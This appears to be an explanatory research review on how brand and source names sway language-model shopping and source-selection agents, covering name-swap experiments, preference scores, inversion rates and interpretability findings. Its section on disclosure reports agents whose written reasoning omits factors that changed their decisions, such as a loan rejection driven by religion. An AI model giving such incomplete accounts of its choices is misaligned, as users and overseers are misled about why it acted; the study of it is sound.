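# Brand familiarity as a hidden decision input in language model agents

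## What it means for an agent to decide by name

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now choose face creams, hotels, news stories and software for people. The models favor some names over others. Researchers have begun to measure how much an option's name affects the choice when everything else about the option stays the same, and to ask whether the name should affect it.

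Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave several models a shopper's question and five product pages to rank. One page came in different versions, including one with its real brand and product name and one that replaced only those names with invented ones. The page's average rank, where 1 is the top, was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones, although nothing else a buyer might care about had changed.

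### Agents and what they already know

An *agent* is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as searching, selecting, buying or granting access. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in a loop. The agent receives a request, sends a search query and gets back up to ten results, each with a title, some content and a web address. It checks the results against the request, then selects one or more, or searches again. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging stage in which agents also negotiate and pay, so a company that the agent passes over may be out of consideration before any person has looked at it.

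An agent's choice draws on two sources of information. One is the text in front of it, meaning the request and the search results. The other is *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and can use without looking anything up. (The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.) Training adjusted the parameters to predict the words that tend to appear near a company's name in reviews, advertisements, complaints and news stories, so the model learned associations with the name rather than storing a separate record of each company. When the name appears in a search result, those associations affect everything the model writes afterwards, including its choice.

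Song and colleagues observed this with prices. When a user asked for a product below a certain price and the listing gave no price, agents would select the item from a retailer they favored and justify the choice by reasoning that this retailer usually sells cheaply. The agents had inferred the price from the retailer's name.

The same can happen with any *named entity*, meaning anything with a proper name that a model may have learned about, such as a brand, shop, app, website, journal, author or software package. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) uses "brand" broadly, to mean the public persona of an organization, product or service, made up of the words and images that identify it and the reputation, values and experiences it evokes. In this sense, newspapers and scientific journals have brands too.

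Three terms recur in this field. *Brand popularity bias* is a tendency to mention or choose well-known names more often than lesser-known ones. *Brand familiarity bias* is the advantage that a name the model knows has over one it doesn't know when the content is the same, as with the product page that slipped from 3.21 to 3.65. *Source preference* is a tendency to select items from one website, shop or publisher over equally good items from another.

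### Frequency, recognition, reputation and quality

Calling a brand "well known" conflates four things: how often its name occurs in text, whether the model recognizes the name, what reputation the model attaches to it, and how good the named thing is. People confuse these because they often go together, but the experiments show that they don't always.

Outsiders can seldom count how often a brand appears in a model's training text, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, so researchers use substitutes. Monaco and colleagues used the monthly number of Google searches for a brand's name. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, compared several measures, including advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation and search interest. They asked six models for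 recommendations in five categories, including cordless drills and cat food, with web search switched off. The models left out many large, established brands. A brand's prominence in the answers was associated with search interest and online conversation, but showed little connection with conventional measures of brand popularity.

Recognition is a property of the model, and it differs from recall. When Malthouse and colleagues added distinctive cues from a missing brand's own positioning, brands that ordinary answers had omitted could reappear, so the models had some knowledge of them that they had not produced unprompted. Recognition also depends on the form of the name. Khan and colleagues found that the small model GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X, though both belong to the same organization.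 Once a model recognizes a name, further fame may add little. In the page-ranking experiment, the page ranked higher with a less popular real brand than with the invented one, but a more popular real brand brought no reliable further gain.

A name can be familiar to a model and still count against an option, so reputation needs to be treated separately from recognition. Song and colleagues tested twelve models on hotel listings that met the same requirements. Ten preferred listings from Booking.com and six avoided those from Expedia, though both are among the best-known names in travel. Reputation also depends on the subject. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health and medicine, and 19% when they were about computer vision.

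Quality is a property of the product and has to be judged apart from the name, since a respected maker can sell a poor kettle. Song and colleagues approximated the quality of each search result by counting how many of the user's requirements it met, according to a judge model that could not see the result's source. Agents tended to prefer sources whose items met the requirements well. A source's reputation in the model therefore carries some information about the quality of its items overall, but much less about any particular item.

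### People do it too

Psychologists have described a similar shortcut in people. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) call it the recognition heuristic. Someone who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it scores higher on the quality being judged. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has the larger population. Roughly two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly said San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio, so the heuristic gave them the right answer. The sample is tiny, but Goldstein and Gigerenzer also cite a larger study by Ayton and Önkal, in which 50 Turkish students who knew little about English soccer forecast 32 cup matches nearly as well as 54 British students did (63% correct against 66%). When only one of the teams was wholly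 unfamiliar to the Turkish students, they picked the other team 95% of the time.

Such guesses succeed because of a chain of correlations in the world. Few people know the size of a university's endowment. But richer universities may appear in the newspapers more often, and people come to recognize the names they meet there. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure how well the whole chain holds by the *recognition validity*,

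α = R / (R + W).

Among pairs in which a person recognizes exactly one of the two objects, R is the number in which the recognized object scores higher, and W is the number in which it scores lower. The validity of recognition is α = R/(R + W). When α is 0.5, choosing the recognized object is no better than guessing, and when α is lower, choosing the unrecognized object is right more often.

Recognition of a brand does not always reflect its quality, since companies can buy mentions and scandals also generate them. A language model also cannot recognize, from training alone, a company founded after its training ended, however good the company is. The comparison with people is imperfect too, because the recognition heuristic treats recognition as all or nothing and ignores further knowledge, whereas a model that recognizes a brand will usually also associate it with a reputation.

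People rely on familiar names when choosing software, even where safety is at stake. Chen and Parker (2023) examined brand familiarity in the choice of mobile apps in *Framing Security Under Time Pressure*, following Parker's (2020) master's thesis on the same question, *The Effects of Security Framing, Time Pressure, and Brand Familiarity*, which Chen supervised. In the thesis experiment, people chose apps using a security score presented as either a degree of safety or a degree of risk. They relied heavily on brand familiarity. The scores also guided their choices and worked best when presented as safety, but that advantage disappeared under time pressure. Parker concluded that people implicitly trust brands they recognize. In an interview study, *Smokers’ and drinkers’ choice of smartphone applications and expectations of engagement*, 8 of 20 participants felt drawn to apps from familiar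 brands or developers, and those whom the interviewers pressed for a reason expected better quality. One participant dismissed an unknown developer as "just some guy who came up with an app".

### Why the input is hidden

A shopper who picks a familiar brand knows it, but a user whose agent does the same may never find out. Someone who asks for a waterproof jacket under a hundred dollars has said nothing about the maker. If the agent then picks one jacket over another because of the maker's name, it is using a criterion the user didn't give it.

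An agent can be swayed by a brand's name without mentioning it in its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) define an *unverbalized bias* as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that its written reasoning seldom cites as a justification. To test a factor, they make two versions of each input, one that emphasizes the factor and one that removes or reduces it. The factor counts as an unverbalized bias if the decision flips significantly more often in one direction than the other, and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it gave religion as a reason in neither. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but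 said in the approval that creditworthiness outweighed it.

Arcuschin and colleagues showed that a model can omit from its stated reasoning a factor that influenced its decision. They tested hiring, lending and university admissions but not brands, so their results don't measure how often models omit a brand's influence. Agents do sometimes mention it, since those that assumed a low price from the retailer's name said so in their reasoning.

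Asking a model which names it prefers is a poor substitute for watching it choose. Khan and colleagues had models state their preferences among sources directly, then choose between texts with the same meaning under different source labels. The agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and kinds of source. Recommendations from memory also differ from those of a store or search engine. A supermarket has a manager who decides what to stock, and a search engine has a ranking and an auction for advertisements. A model recommending from memory generates its list from patterns in its training text, as Malthouse and colleagues point out, so there is no list drawn up beforehand to inspect.

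### Sensible knowledge or harmful bias

The word "bias" in terms such as "brand familiarity bias" is descriptive. Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish a systematic shift in decisions from unfairness, and say that whether a given shift is wrong depends on the task. An agent's reliance on names can be interpreted in two ways.

Deciding by name may be a sensible use of prior knowledge. Established brands, as Monaco and colleagues acknowledge, often go with quality control and satisfied customers. Sellers write their own product pages, and an agent that ignored everything it knew about the seller would discard evidence. An experiment by Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, fits this reading well. They showed three models ten skincare products, one with a real brand and nine with invented ones, all with the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. The models recommended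 the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But in head-to-head comparisons, a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars was enough for an invented brand to win half the time. Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tiebreaker. Across all conditions, it explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, against 82.4% for rating, price and reviews.

Deciding by name may instead be a bias that harms users and newcomers and that others can exploit. Song and colleagues studied pairs of search results in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. They call it an *inversion* when the agent selects the worse result and leaves the better one. Among cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two, the median inversion rate was 68% when the worse result came from a source the model preferred and the better one from a source it avoided. The rate was 2% when the sources were swapped, a difference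 that a tiebreaker would not produce.

The two findings can be reconciled by looking at how each experiment described its products. Chu and Hou expressed the difference between products as a number, which a model can easily compare. The other experiment took its products from live web search, where listings omit details and the agent has to infer from prose what each product offers. Brand names probably influence the agent more when the other evidence is incomplete, as it is in most real shopping.

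Using brand familiarity as a tiebreaker can hurt sellers even when it doesn't hurt the buyer. A buyer who faces ten identical creams loses nothing by taking the known brand. But if every buyer's agent breaks the tie the same way, the other nine brands sell nothing through agents and never collect the reviews that might have set them apart. Song and colleagues add that these selections may be used in later training and strengthen the preference that produced them.

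*Impersonation* means presenting oneself under someone else's name, or something close to it, so knowledge about a name protects the user only if the name is genuine. In the page-ranking experiment, the page did better under an unrelated real brand than under an invented one. Monaco and colleagues note that a seller who tried this with a real brand would be impersonating it.

Which reading is right depends on whether the reliance is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how well names predict quality or safety. Both the calibration and the harm from a mistake can vary by task. A bad face cream wastes a few dollars, while an impostor's app with access to someone's messages can do lasting damage. Researchers have studied agents' use of names far more thoroughly in shopping and source selection than in such security decisions.

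## How the weight of a name is measured

An agent that recommends Nike more often than an obscure maker may be responding to the name or to the shoes, and counting its recommendations cannot separate the two. Monaco and colleagues first calculated the share of answers that mentioned each of more than a thousand brands, then fitted a line relating that share to the brand's popularity on Google. The slope gives the extra mentions per hundred answers that come with a tenfold rise in searches. Because popular brands may also have better products, researchers isolate the effect of the name with experiments that change the name and keep the rest of the option the same.

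### Swapping names on fixed content

A *name swap test* changes only the name on an option and records how the decision changes. For their page-ranking experiment, Monaco and colleagues took 24 shopping questions and collected five product pages for each from the brands' official sites. Four models ranked the real pages, and the researchers chose the page with an average rank closest to 3 as the target because it had room to move both up and down. They then replaced the target's brand, product, technologies, codes and web address with placeholders. Filling these with different names produced versions that were otherwise identical word for word. The other four pages stayed the same. The researchers presented each version in ten orders, with every page in every position equally often, and measured the effect of a name as the resulting difference in the target's average rank.

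Because the brand and the product had separate placeholders, the researchers could also measure how much each name contributed to the effect. The page lost 0.44 positions when all its names were invented, with 0.14 due to the product's name and 0.30 to the brand's.

An invented name has to be unknown to the model, so Chu and Hou generated candidates, searched the web to discard names already in use, and then removed any that a language model recognized, which left 36. Even a name that passes these checks is an imperfect substitute for a new company's name, because it may look made up. Monaco and colleagues suggest testing real brands founded after a model's training ended.

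Where there are many names to compare, researchers can pit them against each other in pairs. Khan and colleagues showed models two articles about the same event, two paraphrases of the same research abstract, or one product listed on two shopping platforms, and varied the source attached to each. Every source met every other source equally often, so a simple percentage was enough to rank them:

preference percentage = comparisons the source won / comparisons it took part in.

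A model that ignored sources would give each of them about 50%.

### Hiding names and restoring them

Real search results are harder to handle because each shop or website offers its own items. Song and colleagues saved agents' searches and replayed them in three versions. In one, they removed the web addresses and replaced each mention of an item's source in its title and text with "the website". In another, they restored only the addresses. The third was the original. The request, search query and items stayed the same, so apart from chance variation, any change in the agent's selections had to come from the restored names.

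When the names were restored, preferred sources gained 5.8 percentage points on average and avoided sources lost 5.9. In nine of the eleven models tested, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the gap between the two groups. Removing a shop's name from the description but leaving its web address would therefore hide little from the agent.

Hiding the names weakened the preferences but did not remove them. The remaining preferences must come from something else in the listings, such as their wording or the details they include. To test the label's effect separately, Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source. They showed each pair four times, with the true addresses and with the addresses swapped, each in both orders. An agent that chose purely by text or purely by position would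 therefore pick each address half the time.

This test measures the share of choices that went to the preferred address minus the share that went to the avoided one. For Llama-4-Maverick in shopping, the difference was 64.7 points, the largest in the experiment. The agent had to choose exactly one item, so the two shares add up to 100%, and a difference of 64.7 points means it chose the preferred address about 82% of the time. Differences calculated this way are twice as large as the departure from an even split.

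### Matching real items and rotating the list

Song and colleagues compared real items as the search had returned them to get a score for each of the hundreds of sources that an agent finds in ordinary searches. Hiding or swapping names doesn't give these scores.

Suppose a user wants a waterproof jacket with a hood for under a hundred dollars, and the search returns ten results. The judge model, which can't see the source of each result, marks which requirements each one meets. If an item from Amazon and an item from Walmart are both waterproof jackets with hoods, and neither listing gives a price, they form a matched pair. The two items have to meet the same requirements, not just the same number of them.

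The agent then sees the list ten times. Each time, every item moves along one place and the item at the end goes round to the other end, so that over the ten runs each item occupies each position once. The researchers compare the two items position by position. For the fourth position, they take the run with the Amazon item in fourth place and the run with the Walmart item in fourth place, and record a difference D:

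- D = 1 if the agent selected the Amazon item in its run but not the Walmart item in the other;
- D = −1 if it selected only the Walmart item;
- D = 0, a tie, if it selected both or neither.

Averaging D for each source would be misleading, because sources face different opponents. One that mostly appears beside websites the agent rarely selects would look better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies rating systems for games, corrects for this by estimating a strength for every competitor from all the results together, so that a win against a strong opponent counts for more. Song and colleagues used a version that allows ties. When source s meets source r, the three outcomes have probabilities

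P(D = 1) = e^(β_s) / Z

P(D = −1) = e^(β_r) / Z

P(D = 0) = ν·e^((β_s + β_r)/2) / Z.

Here β_s and β_r are the ratings of the two sources, e is the constant 2.718…, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is a positive number that sets how common ties are. Z is the sum of the three numerators and makes the probabilities add up to one. The researchers look for the ratings and ν that make the observed outcomes most probable, with a small penalty that keeps ratings finite when a source wins or loses every comparison. Only differences between ratings matter, so they shift all the ratings equally so that they average 0.

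A rating is hard to interpret directly, so they convert it into a *preference score*, τ (tau):

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2)).

This is the probability that the agent selects only the source's item, minus the probability that it selects only the average source's item. The 1 in the formula represents the average source, since e^0 = 1.

For a source with β = 0.5 in a setting where ν = 1, e^0.5 is about 1.649 and e^0.25 about 1.284, so the denominator is 1.649 + 1 + 1.284 = 3.933. The agent selects only this source's item with probability 1.649/3.933, or 41.9%, and only the average source's item with probability 1/3.933, or 25.4%. The remaining 32.6% are ties. The score is 0.649/3.933, or about 0.165, so the model predicts that items from this source will be selected 16.5 percentage points more often than items from an average one. If ties were more common, with ν = 4, the same rating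 would give a score of only about 8 points.

A source's rating can differ from the average by chance, so Song and colleagues redrew their sample of user requests 10,000 times and refitted the model each time. They call a source preferred or avoided only if its rating is reliably above or below the average, after correcting for testing many sources at once. They call the rest neutral, meaning that there is too little evidence to show a preference, though the agent may still have one. Most sources are neutral, including 154 of 175 for Llama-4-Maverick in shopping.

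Giving each source a single rating is also a simplification, because an agent may favor one shop over a particular rival by more or less than their ratings suggest. The correlation between the pairwise results implied by the fitted model and those observed ranged from 0.54 to 0.76.

### Counting inversions

The preference score compares equally good items, so it can't tell whether an agent would give up something the user asked for. The inversion rate measures that. For pairs in which the worse item meets one requirement fewer, again compared at the same position, Song and colleagues use the formula

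inversion rate = cases in which the agent selected only the worse item / cases in which it selected exactly one of the two.

The rate is calculated separately for each combination of sources. The median was 19% when both sources were neutral, which is a useful baseline because agents misread listings and the judge model makes mistakes even when no favored name is involved. The rate was much higher, at 68%, when the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from an avoided source, and much lower, at 2%, when the sources were reversed.

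The denominator leaves out every case in which the agent selected both items or neither, so 68% is not the share of all searches that go wrong. The researchers also used the same runs to sort the sources into preferred and avoided and to count inversions, although with different pairs of items. Some contrast was therefore to be expected, and its size relative to a whole missed requirement is the informative part. The items kept their own text, so the rate reflects every difference between the sources' listings, including the source names.

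### Converting a name into stars or dollars

Choice rates stop being informative once an option wins nearly every time. Chu and Hou divided the real brand's recommendation rate by the one-in-ten rate expected by chance. Because the brand won every trial, the ratio was 10, the highest possible value. A slightly weaker brand or a far stronger one could also have scored 10, and the score did not show that a rival needed only about 0.075 more stars to match the brand.

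Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure such influences in money. They showed models two closely matched products and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium at which the model chooses that product no more than half the time. If the model chooses it 60% of the time at an 8% premium and 40% of the time at a 12% premium, linear interpolation puts the price-equivalent at 10%, or ten dollars on a hundred-dollar pair of headphones. If the model still chooses it more than half the time at 26%, they can report only a lower bound.

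Six conditions looked alike at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Buecheler and colleagues tested sellers' claims rather than brand names, though the same procedure would work with a known name on one product and an invented name on the other.

The weight of a brand name, expressed in stars or dollars, depends on the products, the wording of the request and the model. The dollar figure is not a buyer's willingness to pay, because the model has no budget and may treat a higher price as a sign of quality. If a model gives little weight to price, even a modest preference for a name converts to a large dollar figure, so comparing models also requires a separate measure of how strongly each responds to price.

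### What can spoil a test

The easiest problem to foresee is that an option's position in the list can affect the model's choice. In the page-ranking experiment, the target's average rank was 3.27 when it came first in the list and 3.54 when it came last, a gap more than half as large as the effect of its names. Balancing the order keeps position from favoring any one name, but Buecheler and colleagues point out that it can also make position bias look like indifference between products. A model that always takes the first of two options will choose each product exactly half the time.

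A page's text can reveal its brand even after the name is removed, through a familiar slogan or an unusual ingredient. Monaco and colleagues replaced every name on the target pages and asked the models which real brand each page belonged to. The models answered correctly in 38% of cases. That is an upper bound on how often models recognize a brand in normal use, because the question prompts them to guess, while the ranking task does not. Recognition varied widely by page, from 0% for four of the pages to 100% for both pages from The Ordinary, a skincare brand.

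This leakage apparently did not distort the results of the full swap much. The advantage of the real names was almost unrelated to how often models recognized the page (a rank correlation of 0.10), and no ranking answer mentioned the original brand when the page showed a different one. However, restoring the product's name improved the ranking by 0.24 positions on the 13 pages that models recognized more often and by only 0.03 on the other 11, so that part of the effect may depend on the model's ability to match the text to its original product.

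If a page describes one company's running shoe under another company's name, a model may also rank it lower because the brand doesn't fit the product, rather than because of the brand itself. Monaco and colleagues therefore compared two borrowed brands with each other. Neither brand made the product, so the effect of the mismatch should largely cancel. They also compared the borrowed brands with the true one and estimated the mismatch penalty at 0.08 positions, which was not distinguishable from zero.

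Another problem with experiments on real search results is that the items differ in quality. Matching items on requirements controls only for the qualities that the user mentioned and the judge model can detect. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that its marking is reliable, but the list of requirements can still leave out qualities that matter. In shopping searches, for instance, most models avoided YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. A video or forum post can mention a hood and waterproof fabric without offering a jacket for sale, so an agent has good reason to pass over it. Swapping the labels removes this problem, because the same text appears under both names. It also makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the agent may be reading a listing that the named shop would never have written.

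### Why asking the model is not enough

The ranking a model gives when asked which brands or sources it favors may not match the ranking revealed by its choices, though asking takes much less work than testing those choices. Khan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement varied widely across models and kinds of source.

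The strength of the preferences differed too. The table shows the standard deviation of the preference percentages across 70 shopping platforms. A value of 0 means that every platform won half its comparisons, and a strict ranking from best to worst gives about 29.

| Model | Asked which platform is better | Choosing between identical products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 27.85 | 18.29 |
| Phi-4 | 28.12 | 20.16 |
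| GPT-4.1-Nano | 24.32 | 3.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.76 | 0.41 |

When asked directly, Ministral-8B put the platforms in an almost strict order, but when choosing a listing, it hardly distinguished between them. Stated preferences were also stronger in most of the other comparisons, though a few small models showed the opposite. This gap could exist even if models report their preferences accurately, because a model asked about two platforms has only their names to go on, whereas one choosing between listings also has a description and a price. A near-zero spread between platforms doesn't prove even-handed judgment, because a model that always took the first listing would produce the same result.

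A model's stated preferences sometimes contradict the preferences its choices reveal. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of news outlets with their follower counts on X. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favor outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between articles.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports a related gap for brands. When asked to name a brand in a category, each model gave its own usual answer 89% of the time. When asked to recommend several brands and then pick one, it listed that brand 83% of the time but picked it only 31% of the time. For coffee, the models as a group named Starbucks but picked Stumptown, a smaller roaster. The first brand a model mentions is therefore a poor guide to the one it will choose. This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the comparison of source rankings, because naming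 a brand is not quite the same as stating a preference for it.

### Whether models disclose a name's influence

In their written reasoning, agents sometimes give a shop's name as a reason for their choice. Song and colleagues reproduce two examples. In one, a case of the price guessing described earlier, the agent chose a Star Wars shirt from Walmart over one from eBay "due to typical Walmart pricing". In the other, an agent chose a rug from Home Depot because it expected the shop to show a clear price. These examples were picked as illustrations, so they don't show how often agents disclose such reasons.

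A stated reason can also sound sincere but be incomplete. If the assumed low price were the whole explanation, stating the same acceptable price on both listings would remove the preference. When Song and colleagues did this with five models, all five chose the preferred retailer less often. For Tulu-3-8B the share fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, but for Qwen3.5-27B it fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. An explanation that mentioned only price would therefore have omitted most of what influenced Qwen3.5-27B, perhaps other assumptions about the retailer or the text of the items.

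A researcher could measure disclosure properly by adapting the test that Arcuschin and colleagues applied to attributes such as religion. The researcher would swap the brand name, find the decisions that change, and count how many of their explanations mention the brand. The findings of Arcuschin and colleagues make it plausible that shopping agents leave brand out of their explanations, but they don't show how often this happens.

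Even if models often left the brand name out of their explanations, this would not establish that they were concealing its influence. Concealment implies that the model could have reported the influence and withheld it. A model may instead have no access to what influenced its choice and write a plausible justification from the features in the listing. In both cases, the decision changes with the name and the explanation never mentions it. A model can also cite a name that had no effect on its choice. An agent that cites Walmart's low prices might have chosen the same shirt with no shop named, and checking this requires a second run with the name changed or removed.

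## Where the preference for known names comes from

A brand's name can influence an agent only if training has linked the name to something. The model has to recognize the name and associate a reputation with it, and that reputation has to affect the choice. Researchers have examined each of these steps, but usually in different models and with different kinds of names, so tracing the influence from training text to purchase requires combining results from separate experiments.

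### What makes a model know a name

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured recognition for 4,685 people, companies, tools and other entities. They gave 36 models each name with a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asked what the model knew. A model that didn't recognize the name was to answer "unknown". A judge model then checked whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the description had not given away. The score, called NameRank, is the share of models that passed:

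NameRank = models that recognized the entity / 36.

A score of 0.12 means about four of the 36 models recognized the entity. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so models rarely passed by guessing.

Distinctions alone did little to raise recognition scores. Gold medalists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, against 0.40 for ordinary working researchers. Researchers who wrote prize-winning papers scored 0.53 and inventors of a named machine-learning method 0.65, while the methods themselves scored 0.92. Li and Shi conclude that recognition goes to named works that people discuss in searchable text, rather than to credentials. People often score lower than what they created. The AI search company Perplexity scored 0.89, its founder Aravind Srinivas 0.75, and its co-founder Johnny Ho, a three-time gold medalist in informatics, 0.28.

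Having many users is not enough either. Tuixue.online, a website that tracked US visa appointments, had a peak audience of nearly a million but scored only 0.39. Its users told each other what the site did and seldom wrote its name. A company with loyal customers who rarely mention it online could be just as obscure to a model.

Where the text appears also matters. Computer science professors in the United States scored 0.64, those in China 0.33 and those in India 0.26. Professors at some American universities also outscored professors with similar citation counts at others. Li and Shi attribute these gaps to how much English-language writing surrounds each place. Asking in Chinese moved no group's score by more than 0.04, so the language of the question was not the cause. In a separate set of 258 news events, the peak of public attention predicted recognition much better than its duration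 did. If brands follow the same pattern, a widely publicized launch may make a model more likely to recognize a brand than years of sales with little publicity.

Li and Shi could not count names in the training text of their 36 models. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did so using OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), then asked two OLMo models which entity in a pair was more popular. The rank correlation between the models' answers and the counts was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For products alone, it was 0.65 and 0.72.

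The choice of entities helped produce these high figures. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 rarest and the 200 most common names in their sample and left out the middle. Among the common names alone, the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.51, and among the rare ones to 0.28 and 0.31. The models could tell a common name from a rare one, but were less reliable at ordering two common names. They were also judging popularity rather than choosing which product to buy.

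### Recognition inside the model

Researchers can observe name recognition in a model's internal activity as well as in its answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found one feature that was active on names the model could give correct facts about and another active on names it couldn't. Both features followed this pattern for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

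These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up facts about a player who didn't exist. They found the features in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, but the features also affected the chat model built from it. Later training apparently reused an existing mechanism.

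Other models contain a similar signal. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a simple classifier predicted from a model's internal activity whether a name had occurred in the training text, scoring above 90% for models with more than 2 billion parameters. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly in four Polish models. But in 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes, those models declined to answer only twice and hedged once. A model can therefore answer without hedging even when its internal activity indicates that a name is unfamiliar.

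All three experiments examined whether a model knows a name or answers questions about it. None had a model choose between options, so they don't show that a recognition feature affects what an agent buys. To test this directly, researchers could strengthen the "unknown" feature while an agent reads a famous brand's listing, then record whether the agent still selects that brand.

Asking a model whether it knows a brand would not reliably show whether it does. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognized better, the answers tracked how well known each name was across all the models and had almost no relation to what the individual model had shown it knew.

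### From a known name to a reputation

How often a name is mentioned in training text explains how well known it is better than it explains how highly models rate it. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose news articles by their "journalistic standards", then searched ten large collections of training text for documents containing both that phrase and an outlet's name. The counts did not match the models' rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

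The test rules out only the simple explanation that the models' ranking of outlets reflects how many documents mention each one. It counts a document that accuses an outlet of abandoning journalistic standards the same as one that praises it, so the models may still have learned the ranking from what the documents said about each outlet. The collections were also stand-ins for the models' training data, which is undisclosed.

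A base model already associates some brands with fame and others with approval. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, the base version of Tulu 3, an open model, completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 samples and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. The training text contained both the market leader and the recommended brand, but in different kinds of sentences. This fits Malthouse and colleagues' finding that models favored premium makers of cordless drills and hiking jackets, such as DeWalt and Patagonia, over mass-market ones such as Black+Decker and L.L.Bean.

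Experiments that replace a real brand with an invented one change both the name's familiarity and its reputation. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their brand effect includes everything a model has learned about a company's products, endorsements and customers, and they leave it to future work to separate this from the frequency of the name. So it is still unknown how much of an advantage a brand would have if its name appeared often in a model's training data but the model had learned nothing good or bad about it.

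The best evidence of how a model represents reputation comes from news. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. They scored each reply by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, the score was +6.32 with the *New York Times* name and −4.59 with the *National Enquirer* name. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers considered, those scores correspond to a 99.8% chance of "yes" for the *Times* and about 1% for the *Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the scores closely followed the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources (a rank correlation of 0.88), though the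 model overrated the *Daily Mail*.

Liao and Cao then looked for where in the model the name takes effect. The model processes its input through 28 layers. They ran it on two screenshots that differed only in the outlet's name, copied its internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the credibility score changed accordingly. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers and began to change the score at layer 19. When they strengthened a feature associated with low credibility while the model was rating the *New York Times*, the newspaper's score dropped by 3.63, so the model was using that feature to form its answer.

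In a further test, the outlet's name changed the score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing did. Some of that difference may arise because the question was about the source, not the article. The result also covers only eight outlets and a yes-or-no judgment. It does not show whether a shop's reputation forms in the same way, or whether that reputation then determines what an agent buys.

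### Larger models and later training

Larger models usually have stronger source preferences. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Khan and colleagues had models choose between matching content under different source labels, and the table shows the standard deviations they calculated. A higher standard deviation means stronger preferences.

| Smaller and larger model | News outlets | Research venues | Shopping platforms |
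|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.66, 19.01 | 5.83, 6.92 | 0.00, 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.63, 21.05 | 16.23, 7.71 | 0.00, 6.07 |
| Phi-4-Mini, Phi-4 | 18.21, 19.56 | 11.13, 14.74 | 1.67, 20.16 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-4.1-Mini | 20.96, 18.08 | 15.02, 13.69 | 3.68, 18.29 |

The larger model had the stronger preferences in nine of the twelve comparisons. Khan and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to absorb the preferences in their training text. Factors other than size also matter. Two of the image-reading models that Liao and Cao tested have about 7 billion parameters each, but changing the outlet's name varied the credibility score over a range of 10.9 in one and only 2.3 in the other. Liao and Cao attribute the difference to training data, though the two models also differ in other ways.

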